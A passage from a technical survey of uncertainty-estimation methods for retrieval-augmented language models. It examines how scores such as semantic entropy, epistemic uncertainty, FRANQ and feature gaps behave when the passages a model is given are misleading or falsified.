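Zhou and colleagues did not use semantic entropy. They computed an uncertainty score for each token from the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be the $K$ highest logits at one step and $a_0$ their sum. The method treats them as amounts of evidence for the different tokens and uses them to define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of token probabilities is. The two scores are

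$$\mathrm{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k}{a_0} \big( \psi(a_k + 1) - \psi(a_0 + 1) \big) \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k + 1)}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty. It is the expected entropy of the token probabilities, and it is high when the evidence is spread evenly. EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, and it is high when there is little evidence in total.

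The paper illustrates the idea by asking Qwen2.5-7B who is president of the United States. The four highest logits printed for each prompt give these epistemic scores:

| Text before the question | Four highest logits | EU |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30.62, 25.87, 25.75, 20.35 | 0.038 |
| **A false statement that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election** | 45.28, 32.04, 30.40, 28.60 | 0.029 |
| **A request to think about who won** | 23.25, 21.00, 19.75, 19.00 | 0.046 |

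Without added text, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained but later became outdated. When given the false statement, it answered with the invented name, and its epistemic uncertainty fell even though it had received no true information.

The main experiment had the same result. Epistemic uncertainty fell, as it should, when the correct passage filled a gap in a model's knowledge, but it did not rise when the falsified passage turned right answers into wrong ones. For all three models, the scores were then more tightly concentrated at low values than they had been for the right answers, with the clearest change for Gemma and a modest one for Fanar. A detector that flagged high uncertainty would have missed many of these errors.

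This may not fully carry over to semantic entropy. Fifteen wrong answers could all be different, which would make semantic entropy high, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the wrong answers agreed. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that models often copy a planted answer, in which case the wrong answers would agree and semantic entropy would be low.

EU and AU also have weaknesses. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers EU without changing any token probability, so EU partly reflects an arbitrary offset. AU can be misleading too. In the "Oliver Trump" example, it is about 1.36 nats, close to the 1.39 for four equally likely tokens, but applying softmax to the same four logits gives the first token more than 99.999% of the probability.

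For the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues also averaged only the lowest epistemic scores in each answer. These scores come from the tokens the model was surest of, which may not include the name or date that matters. The comparison covers only questions where the model followed the falsified passage. It doesn't show what happened to uncertainty when the model didn't follow the passage or mixed right and wrong answers, and a warning sign might have been more visible in those cases.

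### A probe compared with plain uncertainty scores

Because uncertainty alone failed, Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. One version averages the hidden states of tokens with especially low or high epistemic uncertainty. The table compares this probe's AUROC with that of three scores that need no training: the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, the model's judgement of whether its answer is true, and LogTokU, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

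| | Log-probability | Own judgement | LogTokU | Averaged probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fanar, TruthfulQA** | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.734 |
| **Fanar, TriviaQA** | 0.774 | 0.672 | 0.683 | 0.765 |
| **Fanar, Math** | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.833 |
| **Qwen, TruthfulQA** | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
| **Qwen, TriviaQA** | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| **Qwen, Math** | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.565 | 0.699 |
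| **Gemma, TruthfulQA** | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.790 | 0.733 |
| **Gemma, TriviaQA** | 0.806 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.818 |
| **Gemma, Math** | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.791 | 0.786 |

Across the nine rows, the probe averages 0.77 and log-probability 0.68. Most of the gain comes from TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, and from the mathematics questions. On TriviaQA, the set closest to ordinary factual questions, the probe is at most 0.012 better than log-probability, and for Fanar it is slightly worse. Log-probability does worst on TruthfulQA, as expected if models repeat misconceptions with confidence.

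Gemma's LogTokU score on TruthfulQA is doubtful. The conference version of the paper gives 0.790, but the earlier preprint, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), gives 0.489, about the same as guessing.

The table shows that hidden states can contain information about errors that plain uncertainty scores miss. But none of these three tests used the falsified passages, so the table doesn't show that the probe would catch the confident errors from the first experiment. Zhou and colleagues also have no principled way to choose the layer for the probe, though the middle layers usually gave the best results.

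### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, proposed a way to tell whether a model's answers vary because it lacks knowledge or because the question has several right answers. Their method adds a candidate answer to the prompt, asks the question again, and measures how much the distribution of answers changes. The change should be large if the model has little knowledge of the subject, and small if the answers vary only because several are valid.

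*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapted the test to computer programs, following the original steps. The experimenters sample several answers, append each one to the original prompt and ask again. They then group the answers by meaning and compute the *mutual information* between the answer in the prompt and the new answer. Let $q(a)$ be the probability of $a$ on the first asking and $q(b \mid a)$ the probability of $b$ when the prompt contains $a$. Then

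$$I = \sum_{a,b} q(a)\, q(b \mid a) \ln \frac{q(b \mid a)}{\bar{q}(b)} \qquad \bar{q}(b) = \sum_a q(a)\, q(b \mid a)$$

The result is 0 if the answer in the prompt makes no difference to the new one.

Suppose that a model at first answers 1986 half the time and 1987 half the time, so that the entropy is 0.69 nats. Mutual information then depends on how the model responds when it sees one of those years in the prompt:

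| Response to the year in the prompt | Chance of repeating it | Mutual information in nats |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores it** | 50% | 0 |
| **Usually copies it** | 90% | 0.37 |
| **Always copies it** | 100% | 0.69 |
| **Usually gives the other year** | 10% | 0.37 |

The entropy of the first answers is the same in the first three rows, so these rows show what the test adds. A model that usually copies whichever year it is given has weak knowledge of the date, or at least knowledge that a single suggestion can override.

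The last row shows where the test's main assumption can fail. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out, the test assumes that uncertainty from an ambiguous question doesn't change when an answer is added. But a model that sees "Laurence Olivier" after "Who has played Hamlet?" may well name another actor the second time. Both answers would be correct, yet the score would be as high as for a model that usually copies the answer it is shown.

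The test also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Mutual information is never larger than the entropy of the first answers, so ten identical wrong answers again give 0. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025), a comparison that used GPT-4o, many cases had the same mutual information, especially where uncertainty was low. These ties make the cases hard to rank.

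Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the test performed badly even on ambiguous questions, which it should handle best. With Qwen3-14B, its prediction rejection ratio was 0.014 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy, and 0.204 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.641.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried a similar test on single tokens. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. For each of the model's most probable next tokens, the researchers build a prompt containing the text with that token added, a document separator, and the original text again. They then record the lowest entropy that any of these prompts produces. A sharp fall from the original entropy means the model readily copies a hint.

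The results were checked against a larger model from the same family, which stood in for a better-informed reader. If the larger model was almost certain of the next token, the smaller model's uncertainty counted as missing knowledge, and otherwise as something like ambiguity. With the LLaMA models, the test separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for the smaller model's ordinary entropy. It failed on the Pythia models, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54. Even on LLaMA, removing the marker between the two copies of the text lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

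Ahdritz and colleagues also trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some with answers that changed at random. The first digit of each question marked its type. When a question had a fixed answer that the model had not memorised, the model copied the answer in the prompt, whether it was right or wrong, but it ignored this hint when the question had a random answer. So a model can learn to respond to hints in the way the test assumes, at least when the question type is clearly marked.

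The test is relevant to misleading passages because models copy wrong hints. A model with weak knowledge easily accepts a false date from a passage and may then repeat it without any sign of uncertainty. An investigator could add only the passage's answer to a closed-book prompt and measure how much the model's answers change. Unlike the original test, this could produce a change even if the model always gave the same answer at first.

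But copying doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Abbas and colleagues found that a model usually followed an altered passage even when it could produce the original value on its own.

### Several sources of variation in one number

Ambiguity and missing knowledge are not the only reasons why answers vary. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, argue that a single entropy figure doesn't tell an operator what to fix, and they divide uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. To measure each component, they vary one thing, hold the others fixed and compute the semantic entropy of the resulting answers:

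| Component | What varies | What stays fixed | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input ambiguity** | Five paraphrases of the question | The model and greedy decoding | Ask the user to clarify |
| **Knowledge gaps** | Five slightly different versions of the model | The question and greedy decoding | Retrieve information or add training data |
| **Decoding randomness** | Five random samples | The question and the model | Change the decoding method |

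The formula is the same in each case. If the five answers are $y_1, \dots, y_5$ and $p_i$ is the probability of answer $y_i$ under the conditions that produced it, then

$$U = -\sum_c \hat{p}(c) \ln \hat{p}(c) \qquad \hat{p}(c) = \frac{\sum_{y_i \in c} p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i}$$

The semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues corresponds most closely to the decoding component, because it is computed from repeated samples of one prompt. Two examples from Gemma 3 27B show why that component is not enough. Asked who voiced Gomez in the *Addams Family* cartoons, the model gave the reference answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding but sometimes gave Ted Cassidy when it sampled. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently gave *The Gangster*, while the reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. Repeated sampling reveals the inconsistency about Gomez but not the error about Matthau. Taparia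 and colleagues suggest that the Matthau error could come from a gap in knowledge or from the phrase "first movie", which might mean a first credited role or a first appearance.

On TriviaQA, the three components predicted errors with these AUROCs:

| | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |

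Decoding randomness was the best predictor of wrong answers for Llama, and input ambiguity was the best for Gemma. Each measure also carries some information that the other doesn't. When Taparia and colleagues divided the questions into thirds by each score, the error rate was 83% for questions in the highest third on both measures. It was still 17% for those in the lowest third on both, so low scores don't guarantee a correct answer.

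The component named after knowledge gaps did no better than guessing, probably because all five model versions share the same base model. Each version adds a small set of weights, trained for one pass over the same data from a different random start. A fact missing from the base model is likely to be missing from all five, so they may agree on the same wrong answer. Disagreement between versions can reveal unstable knowledge, but it is a poor test for knowledge that they all lack.

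The label "input ambiguity" is also questionable. The paraphrases are supposed to keep the question's meaning, so an ambiguous question should remain ambiguous in all five. If the answers change between paraphrases, the cause may be unreliable recall. Kim and colleagues used rewordings to find facts that a model can reach but doesn't always produce. In such cases, an operator who followed the table's remedy would ask the user to clarify a question that was already clear.

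The three numbers also don't add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues note that the components overlap, since an ambiguous question can also make random samples vary more. An entropy of 1.28 nats on the museum question therefore can't be divided into, say, 0.8 from missing knowledge and 0.48 from decoding.

The results also depend on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROCs ranged from 0.334 to 0.598. The lowest was for Gemma's input score, which tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so flagging answers with high uncertainty as wrong would have been worse than guessing.

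All these experiments were closed-book, and none of the three components varies the retrieved passages. In a retrieval system, answers can also vary with the passages, and misleading passages can make the sampled answers agree on a wrong answer, as the falsified passages did.

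## Comparing uncertainty with and without the passages

When the prompt includes the passages, a model's uncertainty can be low because it draws on its own knowledge or because it copies from the passages. A second uncertainty score, computed without the passages, helps separate the two cases. If a model's answers vary among several years without a passage but are consistently 1987 with it, the low uncertainty came from the passage.

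Most methods of this kind use uncertainty to predict whether an answer is right, but not to explain why an answer is wrong.

### Five rules for how uncertainty should change

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose five axioms for how a good uncertainty score should change when passages are added to the prompt. Let $r_1$ be the model's answer without the passages $c$, $r_2$ its answer with them, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ the uncertainty scores of the two answers. Write $r_1 \equiv r_2$ if the answers have the same meaning, $c \models r$ if the passages support the answer $r$, $c \perp r$ if they contradict it, and $c \,\#\, r$ if they have no bearing on it.

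| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Positively consistent** | If the answer stays the same and the passages support it, uncertainty should fall | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \models r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 > U_2$ |
| **2. Negatively consistent** | If the answer stays the same and the passages contradict it, uncertainty should rise | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \perp r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 < U_2$ |
| **3. Positively changed** | If the answer changes from one the passages contradict to one they support, uncertainty should fall | $r_1 \not\equiv r_2,\ c \perp r_1,\ c \models r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 > U_2$ |
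| **4. Negatively changed** | If the answer changes from one the passages support to one they contradict, uncertainty should rise | $r_1 \not\equiv r_2,\ c \models r_1,\ c \perp r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 < U_2$ |
| **5. Neutrally consistent** | If the answer stays the same and the passages are irrelevant, uncertainty should barely move | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \,\#\, r_1 \Rightarrow U_1 \approx U_2$ |

Axioms 3 and 4 both follow from the premise that a false answer should always have a higher uncertainty score than a true one, while the other three axioms are based on intuition.

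No axiom covers a model that swaps one wrong answer for another, a gap that Soudani and colleagues acknowledge. The with-and-without test leaves the same case open. The gap seems large, judging by the published percentages, since only about 1,080 of 3,000 test questions from one dataset met the conditions of any of the first four axioms.

### How existing measures do

The team tested seven uncertainty measures, including predictive entropy and semantic entropy, on Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built to cover subjects of varying fame. The main test used reference answers to decide which axiom applied, so an answer that changed from right to wrong came under axiom 4.

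The table shows the average semantic entropy for Llama on PopQA, with passages from a standard retriever called Contriever. (Soudani and colleagues use a variant that averages the negative log-probabilities of the clusters, so the values can't be compared with those in the museum example.)

| Answer without and with the passages | Entropy should | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right both times (axiom 1)** | Fall | 3.79 | 3.16 |
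| **Same wrong answer (axiom 2)** | Rise | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| **Wrong, then right (axiom 3)** | Fall | 5.09 | 3.01 |
| **Right, then wrong (axiom 4)** | Rise | 4.19 | 3.41 |

Semantic entropy and the other six measures fell in all four groups, including the two where they should have risen. They satisfy axioms 1 and 3 mostly because almost any passage lowers them. Mistral's average semantic entropy on PopQA was 5.66 without passages, 3.73 with an irrelevant passage and 3.26 with a relevant one, so an irrelevant passage lowered it about 80% as much as a relevant one.

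Individual questions vary around these averages. When a right answer turned wrong, Llama's semantic entropy rose for 29% of the questions on PopQA, 36% on Natural Questions and 55% on TriviaQA. The scores with passages are also still somewhat useful for ranking answers, since the wrong answers in the table average about 3.4 and the right ones 3.0 to 3.2. But checking for a rise from the score without passages would usually miss the answers that a passage made wrong.

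With Mistral, every measure satisfied axiom 5 on PopQA but not on the other two datasets. With Llama, the axiom held only in part, and only for the two versions that weight tokens by their contribution to the meaning.

Even axiom 1 may hold less reliably on newer models. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compares the average log-probability of three 2025 models' answers with and without relevant passages, on questions they answered correctly both ways. The passages raised it significantly in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but for none of the three models on Natural Questions.

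### What happens when the passages are false

The axioms rest on two assumptions: the passages are true, and they do not contradict each other. If both hold, an answer that the passages support is a right answer, and it doesn't matter whether an investigator checks the answer against the passages or against the truth. With a false passage, the two checks give opposite results. Suppose a page gives the museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986:

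| Answer without, then with the page | Checked against the true date | Checked against the page |
|---|---|---|
| **1986, then 1987** | Axiom 4: uncertainty should rise | Axiom 3: uncertainty should fall |
| **1986 both times** | Axiom 1: should fall | Axiom 2: should rise |
| **1987 both times** | Axiom 2: should rise | Axiom 1: should fall |
| **1987, then 1986** | Axiom 3: should fall | Axiom 4: should rise |

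The first row shows a context-induced error, in which the model has adopted the page's false date. If the investigator has only the page to go by, a score that satisfies the third axiom would give this wrong answer lower uncertainty because it matches the page. In the second row, the score would give higher uncertainty to the right answer, which the model kept despite the page.

A deployed system has no reference answers, so Soudani and colleagues offer a second version of their test in which a small language model judges whether the passages contradict each answer. This version counts "neutral" as support, so a page with no opening date would count as support for any year.

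They also use the axioms to correct existing scores. Let $\mathcal{E}$ measure how similar the two answers are and $\mathcal{R}$ how strongly the passages support an answer, both from 0 to 1. The corrected score is

$$U_2^{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\, U_2 \qquad \alpha = k_1\, \mathcal{E}(r_1, r_2) + k_2\, \mathcal{R}(c, q, r_1) + k_3\, \mathcal{R}(c, q, r_2)$$

where $q$ is the question. The team chose the constants on 300 separate questions per dataset. The best version measures support with MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, and has $k_1 = k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$. For Llama, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. Across the four measures tested, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

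Nearly all the weight is on $k_3$, so the correction mostly lowers uncertainty when the passages support the final answer. This works well when the passages are reliable. But on the false museum page, a model that switches from 1986 to 1987 has $\alpha = 0.90$, and its uncertainty is multiplied by 0.30. A model that keeps the true date has $\alpha = 0.05$ and a multiplier of 1.15. If both started with the same uncertainty, the right answer would end up with almost four times the uncertainty of the wrong one. Because the correction multiplies the old score, an entropy of 0 stays at 0.

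The corrected score predicts whether an answer is correct but does not identify the cause of an error. When reference answers are available, the conditions of axioms 2 and 4 do separate errors caused by missing knowledge from those caused by misleading context. However, these conditions repeat the test of comparing answers with and without the passages, and the uncertainty scores add nothing to it.

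### FRANQ's two branches

Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, first estimates whether a claim is faithful to the passages and then chooses how to measure uncertainty. Let $T$ mean that a claim is true, $F$ that it is faithful and $\bar{F}$ that it is unfaithful. Every claim is one or the other, so

$$P(T) = P(T \cap F) + P(T \cap \bar{F})$$

and the definition of conditional probability turns this into

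$$P(T) = P(F)\,P(T \mid F) + \big(1 - P(F)\big)\,P(T \mid \bar{F})$$

The split is exact, but each part on the right needs an estimate. Fadeeva and colleagues use different ones for long answers, which they divide into single claims, and for short answers:

| Part | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| $P(F)$ | AlignScore | AlignScore |
| $P(T \mid F)$ | The claim's probability with the passages | Semantic entropy |
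| $P(T \mid \bar{F})$ | The claim's probability without the passages | Sum of eigenvalues |

AlignScore is a small language model trained to rate how well a text supports a statement. The sum of eigenvalues is roughly a count of the different meanings among the sampled answers. To get the claim's probability without the passages, the experimenters keep the words the model has already written, delete the passages from the prompt, and run the model once more to see how probable those words are now:

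$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{t \in S(c)} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $x$ the question and $S(c)$ the positions of the claim's tokens. The short-answer version uses only general measures of the sampled answers, so it doesn't appear to make this comparison.

None of these raw scores is a true probability, so FRANQ learns from labelled claims how often claims with a given score are true. It learns one conversion for faithful claims and another for unfaithful ones. Each conversion is a step function that never decreases as the score rises, fitted by isotonic regression.

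Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being faithful, a 90% chance of being true if it is faithful, and a 30% chance of being true if it is not. Then

$$P(T) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78$$

FRANQ outputs only the 0.78, but the probabilities behind it can also be used to calculate how likely a false claim is to be unfaithful. The chance that the claim is faithful and false is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, and the chance that it is unfaithful and false is $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. If the claim turns out to be false, the chance that it was unfaithful rises from 20% to 64% ($0.14 / 0.22$). This does not establish whether missing knowledge or misleading context caused the error.

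### FRANQ's dataset and results

To test the method on long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues needed claims labelled for both truth and faithfulness. They took 44 questions from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked unsupported statements, choosing the questions whose answers had the most. GPT-4 wrote another 32 questions, such as how solar power generates electricity. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered all 76 questions, with three Wikipedia passages for each question. GPT-4o then split the answers into claims, including 1,782 from Llama 3B alone.

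A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so six students rechecked every claim with one of those two labels. On the Llama 3B claims, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. The labels show whether a claim is true and whether the passages support it, but not what the model would have written without the passages.

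For short answers, the team used 1,000 questions from each of four existing datasets. The table compares FRANQ with the best other method in each case, using the prediction rejection ratio:

| | Long answers: FRANQ | Best other | Short answers: FRANQ | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3B** | 0.223 | 0.207 | 0.541 | 0.525 |
| **Falcon 3B** | 0.354 | 0.258 | 0.477 | 0.464 |
| **Llama 8B** | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
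| **Gemma (4B for long answers, 12B for short)** | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.283 | 0.301 |

FRANQ wins six of the eight comparisons, but its lead on short answers is at most 0.016. The results for long answers are less stable because the test sets contain few false claims, only 25 to 30 each for Llama 8B and Gemma 4B. When the team calibrated on all claims together, Gemma 4B's ratio jumped to 0.401 and Llama 8B's fell to −0.047.

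A claim's probability without the passages gave the most useful result. Among unfaithful claims in Llama 3B's long answers, it detected false ones with an AUROC of 0.667, against 0.585 for the next best measure. It also gives some indication of where a claim came from, since claims that stayed probable without the passages tended to be unfaithful. Ranking claims by this probability would separate unfaithful from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AlignScore separates them better, but it has to compare the claim with the text of the passages.

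### Can the faithful branch catch a copied falsehood?

With its usual settings for long answers, FRANQ is likely to miss a false claim that the model copied from a page. Suppose the page gives 1987, AlignScore puts the claim's chance of being faithful at 0.95, and the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.95 with the page and 0.2 without it (invented numbers, before calibration). The result is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.91$$

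The low probability without the page is the only warning sign, and the formula gives it a weight of just 5%. Using that probability in the faithful branch as well would lower the result to 0.2.

Fadeeva and colleagues made this kind of change when they tested false passages. GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as wrong dates or places, and Llama 3B answered questions from the four short-answer datasets. In this setting, the team found that the probability without the passages was the best choice for the faithful branch. The prediction rejection ratios were:

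| Method | With half the passages falsified |
|---|---|
| **FRANQ** | 0.478 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.447 |
| **Probability without the passages, alone** | 0.412 |
| **Most probable answer's probability, with the passages** | 0.374 |
| **AlignScore alone** | −0.028 |

AlignScore was useless here, as expected when half the passages are false. FRANQ performed best, so the faithful branch can help catch falsehoods copied from the passages if it uses the right measure. But the experimenters knew the passages were corrupt when they chose that measure, and an operator usually doesn't. The standard settings for short answers use semantic entropy in the faithful branch, and semantic entropy is low when the model copies the same false date every time.

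The replacement also has a drawback, because the measure protects against misleading context only where the model already has some relevant knowledge. A model that never learned when the museum opened will give 1986 a low probability without the page, just as it does 1987. Its correct answers from accurate pages will then look as doubtful as its false answers from misleading ones.

### Feature gaps and the ideal model

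Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a definition of uncertainty that would, in principle, expose confident errors. They compare the model's distribution over the next token, $P$, with that of an ideal model that has no gaps in knowledge or ability, $P^*$. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y P^*(y) \ln P(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P^*(y) \ln P^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y P^*(y) \ln \frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

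The first part is the ideal model's entropy, which is above 0 only if the question allows several answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the real model is from the ideal one.

Suppose the year is a single token and the ideal model answers 1986 with certainty, so the aleatoric part is 0. If the real model gives 1986 a probability of 0.6, the epistemic part is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ nats. If a false page lowers that probability to 0.01 and raises the probability of 1987 to 0.99, the epistemic part rises to $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats, while the entropy of the model's own distribution falls to 0.06 nats.

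The difficulty is that nobody has the ideal model. Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with the best possible prompt, meaning the one that brings its answers closest to the ideal on average over all inputs. Nobody can find that prompt either, but it allows them to prove a bound:

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} \le 2\,\lVert W \rVert\, \lVert h^* - h \rVert$$

Here $h$ and $h^*$ are the last-layer hidden states of the real and the ideally prompted model, and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. The team then treats the distance between the hidden states as a sum of gaps along meaningful directions, or *features*, and guesses that three of them matter most when a model answers from passages:

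| Feature | What it should capture | Pair of prompts used to find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Context reliance** | Using the passages instead of stored knowledge | "Look at the context" and "use your own knowledge" |
| **Context comprehension** | Extracting the relevant information | The passages with and without the right answer appended |
| **Honesty** | Not giving an answer the model has reason to think is false | "Be honest" and "be a liar" |

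For each pair, the experimenters run the same answer through the model twice, subtract one set of hidden states from the other, and take the main direction of the differences across many questions. A new answer gets a score for how far its hidden states lie along each of the three directions. The final uncertainty is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights learned from 256 labelled answers.

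The theory does not fully justify this last step. The bound only guarantees that uncertainty is small when the hidden states are close, and three hand-picked features may not capture all of the distance between them. The choice of ideal model also leaves out one of the two causes of error, missing model knowledge. A single prompt cannot contain every missing fact, so if neither the weights nor the passages supply the museum's opening date, the "ideal" model lacks it too, and the gap between the two models won't reflect the missing fact.

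### The gain of 13 points

The tests used questions about scientific papers (Qasper), Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and long stories (NarrativeQA). The abstract of *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports an improvement of up to 13 points in the prediction rejection ratio. An evaluator computes this ratio by withholding the most uncertain answers first and tracking the accuracy of the rest. The ratio is the gain in accuracy over withholding answers at random, divided by the gain from withholding all the wrong answers first, here multiplied by 100.

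| | Qasper: feature gaps | Best other | HotpotQA: feature gaps | Best other | NarrativeQA: feature gaps | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 64.9 | 59.9 | 66.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 38.5 | 55.5 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 58.5 | 59.1 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.5 |

The 13-point figure comes from Llama on HotpotQA. The method's lead over the best rival averages 1.3 points across all nine cases, but the best rival changes from case to case, and an operator would have to pick one in advance. Mistral did badly on NarrativeQA, probably because many of the stories were too long for it. The method also takes little compute, since it needs no extra samples. When Bakman and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it generalized better than a standard probe.

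Bakman and colleagues use the features only to predict whether an answer is right. Despite the feature names, their results don't support taking a low comprehension score as a sign that the model misread the passage, or a low reliance score as a sign that it answered from memory. The best single feature for Mistral was context reliance on Qasper but honesty on the other two datasets, while for Llama it was comprehension on HotpotQA and honesty on the other two. The researchers attribute such changes to randomness in extracting the features from so few examples.

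The method also treats reliance on the context as good, which is reasonable for reading-comprehension tests with accurate passages. But given a false museum page, a model that relied fully on the context would answer 1987. The learned weights could in theory make high reliance a warning sign, but only if the labelled examples included enough false passages.

### Newer methods from 2026

Later work clarifies when a score computed with the passages can mislead. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested how well perplexity detects answers that the passages don't support, regardless of whether those answers are true. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to an answer's tokens. For unsupported details planted in otherwise sound answers, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91.

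With only one retrieved passage, however, the AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD, far worse than guessing. The 0.200 is a rough estimate, because only 7 of the 100 answers behind it were supported. The passage often lacked the key fact, so the model filled it in from its weights with high confidence. With two passages, both AUROCs rose to about 0.75. On human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, the average AUROC was 0.584, so the planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones.

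Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, checks separately whether the sampled answers agree, whether the passages support the answer, and whether the search found anything usable. One system searched a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. When asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours, it looked up Ramesses II, who built a neighbouring temple, and gave that name in all five samples, although the right answer is Seti I. All five samples agreed in 42% of this system's errors and in 59% of an ordinary retrieval system's errors.

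Julka's search records separate these silent errors into those where the search found nothing, so the model answered from its weights, and those where the search found a coherent but wrong part of the graph. This comes closer to identifying a cause than any of the three methods from 2025, though it doesn't show whether the model would have answered "Seti I" without the search. Accepting only answers that passed all three checks raised the share of right answers from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of answers passed.

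Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, applies the with-and-without comparison to the right answer instead of the one the model gave. If $S_{\text{prior}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the right answer's tokens without the passages and $S_{\text{post}}$ the same with them, the score is

$$\mathrm{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{prior}} - S_{\text{post}}}{S_{\text{prior}}}$$

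limited to the range from 0 to 1. If a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the score is about 0.91. Before the limits apply, a negative value means that the passages made the right answer less likely, which is direct evidence of harm. The standard score turns all such values into 0, and hides it. The method needs the right answer in advance, so it suits an investigation after the fact and not a live warning system.

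*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes another approach, which asks the model to state what the passages imply and what it believes on its own before it answers. This can reveal whether a right answer came from rejecting a false passage or from ignoring it. But corrupting the model's written reasoning changed the final answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash a great deal and those of Claude models hardly at all, so the stated beliefs may not determine the answer.

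Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, build both sources into the training of a model that should decline when neither can supply the answer. They sort training questions by whether the model usually answers correctly without passages, and whether the passages contain the answer. An error in each group would suggest a different explanation:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages do not |
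|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Misreading or an unstable answer | The passages distracted the model |
| **Model does not know it** | The model failed to use the passages | Missing knowledge that retrieval did not fill |

Two small classifiers then learn to predict the group from the model's hidden states, one with the passages in the prompt and one without. Each divides its belief between "supported" ($S$), "unsupported" ($U$) and undecided. The conflict score is

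$$\kappa = m_{\text{without}}(S)\, m_{\text{with}}(U) + m_{\text{without}}(U)\, m_{\text{with}}(S)$$

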